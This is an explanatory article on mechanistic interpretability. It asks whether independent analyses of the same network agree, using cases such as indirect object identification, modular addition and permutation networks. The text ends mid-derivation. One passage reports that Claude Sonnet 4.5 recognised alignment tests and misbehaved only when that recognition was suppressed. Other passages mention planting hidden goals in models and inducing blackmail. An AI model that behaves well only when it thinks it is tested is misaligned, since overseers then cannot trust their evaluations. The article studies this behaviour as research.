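# Do independent analysts reach the same explanation of the same neural network?

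## What counts as the same network and as the same explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. Chris Olah coined the term and first used it publicly in 2020, for work on networks that classify images, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). Within about a year, researchers were applying the approach to language models too. Developers design the training process, but training produces the network's inner workings, so nobody has a blueprint to check an explanation against. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares the job to reverse-engineering an engine or a piece of software. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, hypothesise what the parts do and how they interact, and test those hypotheses.

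Another way to check an explanation is to see whether a second analyst, working separately, reaches the same one. Published papers allow this comparison in a few cases, but it is easy to get wrong because two papers that seem to conflict may describe different networks, or the same network at different levels of detail.

### Parts of a network, and how researchers test them

A network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. As the network processes a particular input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations.

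Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component take input from this stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads copy information from some positions in the text to others. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are layers of neurons that transform the information at each position separately. (An MLP can also be a whole network, like some that researchers have trained to do arithmetic.) Because each component only adds to a shared sum, researchers can break the computation down into the contributions of individual components, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A circuit is a subset of these components and their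 connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour.

The simplest test of such a proposal is ablation: overwrite a component's output and see what changes. Zero ablation puts zeros in its place, mean ablation puts in the average over a dataset, and resample ablation puts in the output from a different input. (The choice among them can change which circuit comes out.)

Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, the experimenter first runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the saved Louvre version, and checks whether the scores for the next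 word have shifted from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this layer by layer gives a map of where the landmark matters. In symbols, the effect of patching a set of components $S$ on a prompt $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]}))$$

where $f(x)$ is the normal output, $\tilde{h}$ stands for the saved activations, and $M$ is some score, such as the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris". The two prompts are both English and both about the location of a landmark, so the experiment cannot reveal the parts that handle English or locations in general. Saved activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would pick out the language of the prompt instead. A patching result is always about the difference between two prompts.

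The parts an analyst finds also depend on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a tiny circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer turns the combination into "Prize". Suppose one analyst patches activations from random words into a normal run and finds that the head, the neuron and the representations of both words are all necessary. A second analyst starts from the random words, restores one normal activation at a time, and finds only the neuron, because its restored output already includes everything the head contributed. Neither analyst has made a false measurement, but they list different parts for a circuit that is completely known.

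Circuits found in real networks are usually incomplete. Researchers call a circuit faithful to the extent that it reproduces what the full network does, and Barez and colleagues say that circuits usually capture 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Two incomplete circuits could therefore each be right about a different part of the behaviour.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will match a single concept, which individual neurons often fail to do.

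### Three senses of "the same network"

In the strictest sense, two analysts study the same network when they study identical weights, for instance by downloading the same file for GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. If one reports that ablating a certain head destroys a behaviour and the other reports that it does not, with the same inputs and the same kind of ablation, at least one of them has made a mistake. Two accounts of a mechanism can directly contradict each other only when the weights are identical. Even then, differences can come from the tools. SAEs start from random numbers, as networks do, and Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same network and data from different seeds, often share fewer than half their features.

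In a looser sense, two networks are the same if they share an architecture, data and task but were trained from different seeds, the random starting points of training, and so have different weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models that differ only in seed, using two-dimensional maps of their internal structure. The large-scale shape was very similar in all four, including an outgrowth that the researchers named the "spacing fin". But in only two of the models, a group of tokens broke away from the main body as the fin developed. An accurate account of that break, based on one model, would be wrong about two of the others.

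In the loosest sense, two networks count as the same if they were trained on the same task, even if their architectures differ. One such task is indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 share one circuit for this task, while the Pythia models, a family of open language models in many sizes, share another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses these findings as a test case.

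When two analysts study retrained networks or different architectures, their accounts may differ and both be true. A second network can refute only the claim that an explanation generalises. This matters because papers often study a few networks and draw conclusions about all networks that learn a task. Such conclusions rely on the universality hypothesis, that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal mechanisms. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations converge too, and they find the weak form better supported. If small networks trained on one task can learn circuits with nothing in common, then, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) points out, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task, and finding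 one of them would explain only a fraction of what the model does.

### Four levels of agreement

Two accounts of a network can agree or disagree about:

1. components: which heads, MLPs, neurons or connections matter;
2. roles: what each of them does;
3. the algorithm: what procedure they carry out together;
4. predictions: what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

In the Nobel example, the analysts disagree at level 1 over whether the head belongs on the list. They could settle that and still disagree at level 2 if one thought the head copied any preceding word and the other thought it copied only names.

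Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at another. The clearest evidence comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which studied five Pythia models on a copying task, where the model sees a sequence like A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. The team drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran an automated circuit-finding method three times for each model and token set, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands had visibly different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections selected for one band also helped on the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, which suggests that the models copy rare and common tokens by the same mechanism. To check that their tests could detect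 different mechanisms, the team trained small transformers that used different components for two different rules, and the tests picked up the difference. Finer specialisation, at the level of token positions or of features inside a component, remains possible. With that reservation, the accounts differ at level 1 and agree at level 3.

At level 3, it is also hard to decide how finely to describe an algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) give the example of breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting all of a point's neighbours before going further. One programmer may implement it with a linked list and another with a queue. The compiled code can look very different, but most people would still say that both had written the same algorithm. The paper makes the same argument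 about networks that add numbers as on a clock face, which earlier researchers had credited with distinct algorithms. This may be a discovery of real agreement, or the disagreement may disappear only because the description is vaguer. Sun and Toneva offer a formal criterion, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. At the very least, anyone who claims that two networks share an algorithm needs to specify the level of detail at which they share it.

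Predictions are the level that matters most in practice. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs". Predictions also let analysts compare explanations that share no vocabulary, such as one in terms of attention heads and another in terms of SAE features, because both can be used to predict an output. Barez and colleagues propose testing an explanation directly by giving it to people, asking them to predict the network's output on new inputs, and measuring how much better they do than people without it. They also note that studies with human participants are expensive.

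### Four outcomes of a comparison

An earlier account is *confirmed* when a later team's tests support the claim as originally stated. It is *refined* when its core stands but the later team adds a missing component, corrects a role or narrows the range of inputs. In the Nobel case, the later team might discover a backup head that takes over when an experimenter ablates the main one. An account is *joined with a rival* when further work shows that the two competing accounts are partial descriptions of one mechanism. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with a case like this, in which two peer-reviewed studies reached opposite conclusions about how networks multiply permutations and a third study found each of them partly correct. An account is *contradicted* when its claim turns out to be false of the networks it was about.

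An account can do well at one level and badly at another, so each outcome applies to a claim at a particular level rather than to a whole paper. The line between "refined" and "contradicted" is also somewhat blurred. Authors defending their work tend to call a correction a refinement, while authors announcing something new are tempted to call a refinement a contradiction. The fairest way to decide is to compare the new result with the original claim, including how general that claim was. If a paper claims that all networks of a certain kind use a mechanism, and a newly trained network of that kind does not, the generalisation is contradicted, but the account of the original network may still be accurate.

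### What makes two analysts independent

Agreement is good evidence only if the analysts could easily have disagreed. Ideally, they would have no co-authors in common, write their own code, and choose their own inputs, metrics and methods. Neither would know the other's answer before settling on their own.

Mechanistic interpretability is a small field, and its researchers are not fully independent of one another. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, is the first author of an early and influential account of modular addition and a co-author of one of the two rival accounts of permutations. He also wrote TransformerLens, which he describes as a library for doing mechanistic interpretability on GPT-2 style models, and co-wrote the guide to patching from which the Colosseum example comes. His glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, is an attempt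 at a canonical source for the field's terms. Shared tools and terms make results easier to compare and errors easier to find, but a bug in the library or a questionable practice in the guide could affect several accounts that appear to be separate. Co-authorship also connects researchers across the field. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and a number of smaller organisations, including people from several of the teams whose accounts are being compared.

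Training also narrows the range of explanations that researchers are likely to reach. ARENA, a free course that many newcomers take, has students locate induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated sequences) with TransformerLens, find the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, and interpret a network trained on modular arithmetic. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* also lists an exercise on a network that plays Othello. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* covers much of the same material. According to *how arena course material gets made*, ARENA's exercises are developed from replications of published results. A researcher trained this way has therefore already worked through the accepted explanations of most of the field's famous cases, and will probably recognise those explanations faster than different ones.

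The most independent evidence may therefore come from people who did not know they were repeating earlier work. Researchers in natural language processing had their own workshops and methods for analysing the insides of language models years before mechanistic interpretability arrived. Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that the newer community often reinvents their methods and rediscovers their findings. Overlooking earlier work is a scholarly failing, but a finding is more credible when two groups reach it without knowing of each other's work.

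When researchers share the same training and software, there is reason to discount their agreement, because their common habits may have produced it. Those habits cannot explain why the researchers reach different conclusions, so there is much less reason to discount their disagreement.

### Which cases exist to compare

The cases in the following sections (permutations, modular addition, IOI, induction heads, Othello and arithmetic) are far from a random sample, because they are the ones that people published. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often report on selected examples, or on behaviours where a method performs well, and may leave out the failures. Lan and colleagues add that replications and negative results tend to end up in blog posts, chat servers and private correspondence, because checking other people's work brings little prestige. Published comparisons may overstate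 disagreement, because a team that re-examines a circuit and finds everything in order has little to publish. But a team that cannot make sense of a network at all has even less to publish, which would make the field look more successful than it is. Nobody knows the size of either effect. The scores that each case receives, by level and by outcome, therefore describe only these cases and cannot be used to estimate how often interpretability findings hold.

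## Four views of why explanations agree or differ

When two teams explain a network differently, the cause may be how much of the network each team saw, the tests they relied on, how hastily they published, or the assumption that there was only one explanation to find. Researchers have defended each of these views, and each leads to different expectations about the results of further work. One person can hold several of them. Bilal Chughtai, for example, is the first author of one of the two rival accounts of permutations. He later co-wrote a paper on how much circuit scores depend on method, and he also co-wrote Google DeepMind's case for giving up on complete explanations.

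### Rival accounts describe parts of one mechanism

The most optimistic view starts from the universality hypothesis. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as the third of three claims about neural networks, drawn from their work on image classifiers. The claims are that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They deliberately stated the claims strongly, comparing them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which survived while the third turned out to be badly wrong. They had only anecdotal evidence for universality, chiefly that neurons which detect curves kept turning up in image networks of different designs. They also warned that different features can be mistaken for the same one because they respond to many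 of the same pictures, as detectors of fur texture and dog bodies do.

Universality is the view that training keeps arriving at the same mechanism. If it is right, two accurate accounts of how networks do a task describe the same mechanism, and they differ only because each team looked at a different part or at a different level of detail. Further work should combine them. McCracken and colleagues say they have done this for modular addition. Earlier researchers had described "clock" networks, which add angles, and "pizza" networks, which average two points on a circle, as using different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues argue that both follow one template, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates and the network picks the candidate that the sets have in common. They think one of the rival accounts of permutations also fits, and they offer universality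 as a testable conjecture for the whole family of mathematical tasks that includes modular addition and permutations.

Supporters of this view can test whether such a merged account is more than a vaguer description by checking whether it makes predictions of its own. For example, the template for modular addition implies that the number of different wave frequencies in a network's neurons should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus (the size of the clock), which anyone can check by training more networks.

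Olah and colleagues write that if universality were false, circuit research would still be possible but would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society. They compare this to studying anatomy in a world where every species had unrelated organs.

### Too many explanations pass the accepted tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the field's own criteria can single out one explanation. They divide an explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the part of the network that carries it out). Some researchers look for the where first, by finding a circuit whose outputs match the full network's, and then work out what it does. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search for neurons that match its variables, so that changing the neurons has the same effect on the output as changing the variable.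 An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that can meet the chosen criteria.

A network can harmlessly have several explanations, because people may want to explain different behaviours or describe one behaviour in more or less detail. Méloux and colleagues set these cases aside. They call two explanations incompatible only if both cover the same behaviour and simplify the network by the same strategy, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. When they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, they found large numbers of incompatible explanations with perfect scores. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow these to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suspect people expect a unique explanation partly because a single coherent story is appealing and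 the lack of a definite conclusion is uncomfortable.

This leads to a sceptical view of agreement. If thousands of explanations would pass a test and two teams arrive at the same one, the test cannot be the reason they agree. The reason may be their shared training.

The inference is not conclusive, because the explanation that both teams chose might stand out in some way that the official criteria miss, such as by continuing to work on unusual inputs. The networks in these experiments were also tiny. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

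### Researchers publish before they have tested enough

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) copied another team's set-up and arrived at a different explanation. Stander and colleagues draw a less radical conclusion from this dispute, arguing that a proposed mechanism is only a theory until someone has thoroughly tested it. When certain neurons show a striking pattern during a task, more than one theory of what they are doing will usually fit. To choose between theories, an experimenter has to break the network in specific ways and compare the damage with what each theory predicts. Stander and colleagues formed their hypothesis before they did this, but became confident in it only afterwards. They found the work difficult even though they had advantages that nobody has with a language model, including a complete list of possible inputs and a task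 that mathematicians understand very well.

If many explanations pass a test, someone who holds this view would see this as a reason to add more tests. Méloux and colleagues partly agree. One of the remedies they discuss is to require that an explanation account for every part of the network's state and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examine how researchers score circuits. They list six choices that researchers make in any ablation experiment, such as whether to remove whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which positions in the text to do so. In the seven earlier studies they compared, no two teams had made all the same choices. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the method as well as the circuit.

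They call for more precise claims, which is not quite the same as calling for stricter tests. In their view, there is often no single correct method, because the ablation helps to define the task. In the sentence about John and Mary, the model has to end with "Mary". An analyst who uses zero ablation is looking for everything involved, including whatever makes the model produce a name. An analyst who uses mean ablation assumes the model will produce a name and looks only for the parts that choose between the two names. Two teams could report different circuits for this sentence and both be right, because they asked different questions, but readers can see this only if the teams say exactly what they tested.

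Lan and colleagues put more of the blame on institutions. The field has no widely enforced standard for auditing an experiment, so a conflict between two peer-reviewed papers can remain unresolved until someone happens to write a third. They want shared guidelines and review that continues after publication, although they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

### A useful explanation need not be the only one

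According to the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control what a network does. Whether other explanations would work as well matters less. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view as one possible response to their own results and connect it with the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein.

Van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and pointed out that such a question is incomplete until the context supplies a contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not somebody else, why the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it when he could have thrown it away. A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. Activation patching is similar, since its result depends on the second prompt the experimenter chooses. Achinstein stressed the audience. One person explains something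 to make another understand it, so how good the explanation is depends partly on who wants it and why. Neither philosopher was writing about neural networks, and the emphasis on control comes mainly from interpretability research.

An earlier dispute shows the difference this makes. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and lead analysts to misdescribe how the network works. Wu and colleagues, whose method they had criticised, replied in part that their explanations still predicted the network's behaviour and allowed people to manipulate it. Both sides could be right, because the first group was asking whether an explanation described the network's normal operation, while the second was asking whether it was useful for prediction and manipulation.

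Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team made pragmatism a research programme in December 2025, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been aiming for complete reverse-engineering and was disappointed by its own progress and that of others. One obstacle was self-repair. When an experimenter disables one component, others may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. This is also a problem for anyone who hopes that stricter ablation tests will settle most disputes. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a "proxy task", a test on current models with an objective result. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes while it reasons. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability.

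The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to zero, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than this simple method.

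A proxy task can also test understanding. Google DeepMind accepts any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation, provided that researchers do not state it purely in the field's own vocabulary. For example, showing that an intervention makes a model commit blackmail more often is better than showing that a feature is "causally meaningful". The team also thinks that a network has some legible structure behind its main behaviours and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. If so, different analysts should usually find the same legible structure but give different accounts of the rest.

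The post argues that complete explanations are unnecessary. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, from January 2026, goes further and argues that several different explanations can be acceptable. Its standard is an explanation good enough for debugging, which "need not be unique" as long as it is sufficient to explain and control the behaviour within a stated scope.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes the programme as a hybrid that keeps the tools of interpretability but judges success by a chosen downstream measure. It calls this hybrid appealing but "quietly broken". A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

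The DeepMind team itself raises a more specific difficulty with the Sonnet example. The direction that the researchers subtracted may have been mixed up with concepts related to misbehaviour, so that removing it caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this, but both explanations fit the 8% figure, and they have opposite implications for whether the model is safe. A pragmatist can fairly answer that this calls for another experiment to separate the two, but that means pragmatists cannot always ignore which explanation is true.

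### Where the views part

The views lead to different predictions on five points. Their proponents have not stated most of these predictions explicitly, so the table gives what each view implies.

| Disputed point | Parts of one mechanism | Too many explanations pass | Weak tests | Usefulness is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do rival accounts merge? | Usually, at the level of the algorithm | Some do; others remain incompatible at the same level of detail | Sometimes; often a decisive test eliminates one | Only worth pursuing if the merged account predicts or controls more |
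| Do findings survive retests by others? | The algorithm does, even in retrained networks; exact components may not | Yes on the same test, but a fresh search may find something else | Well-tested findings do; those based on observation alone often fail | Predictions and interventions hold within their scope; the story behind them may change |
| Does method fix the result? | It determines which part a team sees first | It narrows the choice, but several explanations remain | It has a large effect, which precise claims make visible | Use whichever method does best on the task |
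| Is there a single right answer? | Yes, at the right level of abstraction | Not under current criteria | Usually, once the question is precise | Perhaps, but nobody needs it |
| Do analysts who do not know the answer find it? | Yes, or they find parts that fit together | They find something that passes, and match each other mainly through shared habits | Yes, if they test carefully | They find enough for the task |

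Some kinds of evidence separate the views better than others. If a second team reruns a published test and gets the same result, that is evidence against carelessness in the original work. It does little to answer Méloux and colleagues, because any of the incompatible explanations would have passed again. An independent analysis from scratch provides much stronger evidence.

Having analysts use the same method helps separate the worry about weak tests from the worry about too many explanations. Miller and colleagues argue that nobody can say which circuit is best without specifying the prompts, the ablation and the metric. If method is the main problem, analysts should mostly agree once they fix all three. More careful reporting will not be enough if many incompatible explanations still pass.

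Whether a network has a single right explanation is partly a philosophical question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. Explanations can therefore be right or wrong, but two different ones might still fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues point to a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. If interpretability produces similar pairs, researchers won't be able to choose between them by experimenting on the network's behaviour.

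Blind tests avoid part of this problem because the organisers can plant the answer themselves, but what a success shows depends on what they planted. Google DeepMind recommends exercises in which one team trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to discover it. Success shows that the second team's tools are useful, but the team may have learned very little about how the model pursues the goal. To test whether analysts converge on the same mechanism, the organisers would have to plant a known algorithm and ask several teams to recover it separately.

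## Multiplying permutations: two conflicting accounts and a third that joined them

The clearest published conflict between two explanations concerns small networks that learn to multiply permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement, in this case of five cards in a row. Multiplying two permutations means finding the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. By convention, $xy$ means $y$ first and then $x$. The order matters. Swapping the first two cards of ABCDE and then reversing the row gives EDCAB, but reversing first and then swapping gives DECBA.

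Five cards have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply, and each answer is one of the same 120 permutations. Researchers train a network on a fraction of the pairs and test it on the rest. These networks "grok", meaning they memorise the answers to the training pairs early and only much later start to answer the others correctly.

The network has a single hidden layer, typically of 128 neurons. Each neuron looks up one number for $x$ and another for $y$ and adds them. This sum is its pre-activation. A function called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone, and the neuron raises or lowers the score of each possible answer $z$ in proportion to the result. The whole network fits on one line:

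$$f(z\mid x,y)=w_b(z)+\sum_i w_u^i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[w_l^i(x)+w_r^i(y)\big]$$

Each neuron $i$ has three lists of 120 numbers ($w_l^i$, $w_r^i$ and $w_u^i$), and the network has one more list, the bias $w_b$, which is the same for every question. An explanation of the network has to show why these lists together give the right answer.

### Groups, cosets and representations

The 120 permutations form a group, which mathematicians call $S_5$. Multiplying any two of them gives another, one of them changes nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. (Multiplication in a group must also be associative, which holds automatically for rearrangements.)

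A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. If the cards are numbered 1 to 5 by starting position, the 24 permutations that leave card 5 in position 5 form a subgroup. Following each of these with a swap of positions 1 and 5 gives all the permutations that put card 5 in position 1. This set is a coset of the subgroup. There are five such cosets, one for each position where card 5 can land, and every permutation belongs to exactly one. Doing the swap first gives a coset from a second family, which groups permutations by which card ends up in position 5.

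A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations: $\rho(x)\rho(y)=\rho(xy)$. The obvious choice is a 5×5 matrix that shuffles five coordinates. It has a redundant part, because shuffling five numbers never changes their sum. Removing that part leaves the "standard" representation, which uses 4×4 matrices and is irreducible, meaning it can't be split into smaller representations. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations. Another is the "sign", which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

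The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the 5×5 matrices, the trace is the number of cards that stay in place, and for the standard representation it is one less. Both traces are therefore largest for the permutation that moves no cards.

### The first account: multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with these matrices. It looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, uses its neurons to multiply them, and then scores each candidate answer by a trace:

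$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big)=\operatorname{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1})$$

If $z$ is the right answer, $xyz^{-1}$ is the permutation that moves nothing, and the trace is largest. The idea generalises Nanda's earlier account of modular addition, where the matrices are rotations and the trace is a cosine.

The team analyzed one trained network and presented four lines of evidence. First, the network's scores correlated with the traces of only two representations, the standard (0.767) and the sign (0.509). Together these explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When the team removed the remaining variation, the network's error on test questions fell by 70%.

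They then examined the weights applied to the two inputs. These could have used 120 independent patterns but used only 17, which are the 16 entries of the standard matrices plus the single entry of the sign. A look-up table for the two representations would use the same 17.

The neurons also divided cleanly into 119 for the standard representation, 7 for the sign representation and 2 that never fired. The team could reconstruct the product matrix $\rho(xy)$ almost perfectly from the joint activity of the standard neurons, although the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in that activity.

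Finally, they ran ablations. The network's loss, a measure of error on which uniform guessing scores about 4.79, was 0.0000024. Removing the part of the neurons' activity corresponding to the standard $\rho(xy)$ raised the loss to 7.55. Removing the parts corresponding to $\rho(x)$ or $\rho(y)$ alone made no difference, as the proposed algorithm implies.

The same signs appeared in both MLPs and transformers, on seven different groups. But when Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on $S_5$ from different seeds, the networks learned different representations, and different numbers of them. The team was puzzled that the networks learned the standard representation much more often than another 4×4 representation, "standard-sign", which would have worked better for the same total size of weights.

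### The second account: checking where cards land

Stander and colleagues recreated this set-up and at first saw the same concentration on particular representations. Then they plotted the pre-activations of individual neurons. A neuron's pre-activation took only a handful of values across the 120 permutations, and permutations from the same coset had the same value.

Their worked example is a neuron that detects whether card 5 ends up in position 1. The first permutation, $y$, puts card 5 in some position. The second, $x$, fills position 1 with whatever card it finds in some position. Card 5 reaches position 1 only if these are the same position. The neuron uses these numbers:

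| Position | Added if $y$ puts card 5 here | Added if $x$ fills position 1 from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

Suppose $y$ moves card 5 to position 2. If $x$ then fills position 1 from position 2, card 5 ends up in position 1 and the pre-activation is −2 + 2 = 0. If $x$ fills it from position 1, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2, and the neuron fires. If $x$ fills it from position 4, the sum is −4, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron does not fire despite the mismatch. Of the 25 combinations of these two positions, 5 are matches, 10 are mismatches that make the neuron fire and 10 are mismatches that do not. A partner neuron with all the signs reversed fires for those last 10. At least one of the pair therefore fires whenever card 5 is not in position 1, and this favours the answers that put it somewhere else. With neurons for all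 25 combinations of card and position, the network can find the right permutation by elimination.

Other neurons use cosets of other subgroups. $S_5$ has only 156 subgroups, so Stander and colleagues could test every neuron against all of them. They did this for 128 networks on five cards, and did the same for 100 networks on six. In over 99.2% of the neurons, the numbers varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and in most of these they hardly varied there at all. When the team deleted the neurons that did not meet this standard, 126 of the 128 five-card networks kept exactly the same accuracy, and the other two dropped to 99% and 98%.

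They also intervened on the networks to test predictions. If the two inputs to each neuron have to cancel, reversing the sign of one should break the network, while reversing both should do no harm. Accuracy was 0% with one sign reversed and 100% with both reversed. Swapping the weights for $x$ with those for $y$ should also break the network, and accuracy fell to 1%. The ReLU hides half of the mismatches, so replacing it with the absolute value, which makes negative sums positive, should help. This cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

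They then reviewed the earlier team's evidence. They accepted that the scores correlate with traces and that the relevant weights matter to performance, but argued that cosets explain both facts. In their view, the network in effect counts the cosets that $xy$ and $z$ share. For cosets of the "card 5 in position 1" kind, this count is the number of cards that $xy$ and $z$ put in the same place, which is also the number that $xyz^{-1}$ leaves where they are. That number equals the standard trace plus one. For this representation, the two accounts in their ideal forms therefore imply the same scores, so measuring the scores could not show which account is right.

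They could not replicate the other two lines of evidence. They found no sign of a look-up table of matrices or of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for the sign, where the "matrices" are single numbers. They also pointed to a fact that the matrix account does not predict. Neurons for the same coset had similar effects on the answers, with an average correlation of 81.4%. Neurons for different but related subgroups, such as those that fix card 1 and those that fix card 2, had an average correlation of −0.2%, even though they often belonged to the same representation.

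Stander and colleagues used the same architecture as Chughtai and colleagues and knew their published explanation, but still disagreed with it. The two teams were also in touch. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

### What neither account explained

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the two mechanisms as "mutually inconsistent" explanations of the same model. But each team trained its own networks, so each could have been right about the networks it studied.

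Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, ruled out the simplest version of this possibility. (Wilson Wu was not part of the 2023 dispute about dormant pathways.) In every network they examined, each neuron both drew on a single irreducible representation and had inputs that were constant on cosets. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons combine to give the right answer.

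The matrix account does not explain how a layer of ReLUs could multiply matrices, which is its crucial step. The coset account relies on numbers that cancel on a match, but many sets of numbers would do that, and some would be useless, for instance if their sums for mismatches were also close to zero. It also barely constrains the numbers a neuron uses to adjust the scores, and it leaves out the bias, which is large in practice.

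Wu and colleagues fill these gaps with geometry. In the standard representation, each permutation rotates or reflects four-dimensional space. That space contains five evenly spaced vectors, the counterpart of the corners of a tetrahedron, and every permutation simply shuffles them among themselves. The paper's term for such a set is a $\rho$-set. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$ from the set $\mathcal{B}$, and all the neurons in a circuit share one further vector, $a$. Together they compute

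$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,\,b'\in\mathcal{B}} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big]$$

The numbers in the table above come from measuring how far each of the five vectors points along the vector $a$. This gives five values, $v_1$ to $v_5$, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The coset account allows a neuron for a different card and position to use five unrelated numbers, but Wu and colleagues found that, in networks that fit their account, every neuron in the circuit uses the same five values.

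This is what makes the circuit work. For the standard representation, the formula reduces, apart from a constant, to a penalty for each card:

$$\text{score}(z)=-\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[v_{m_j}-v_{k_j}\big]$$

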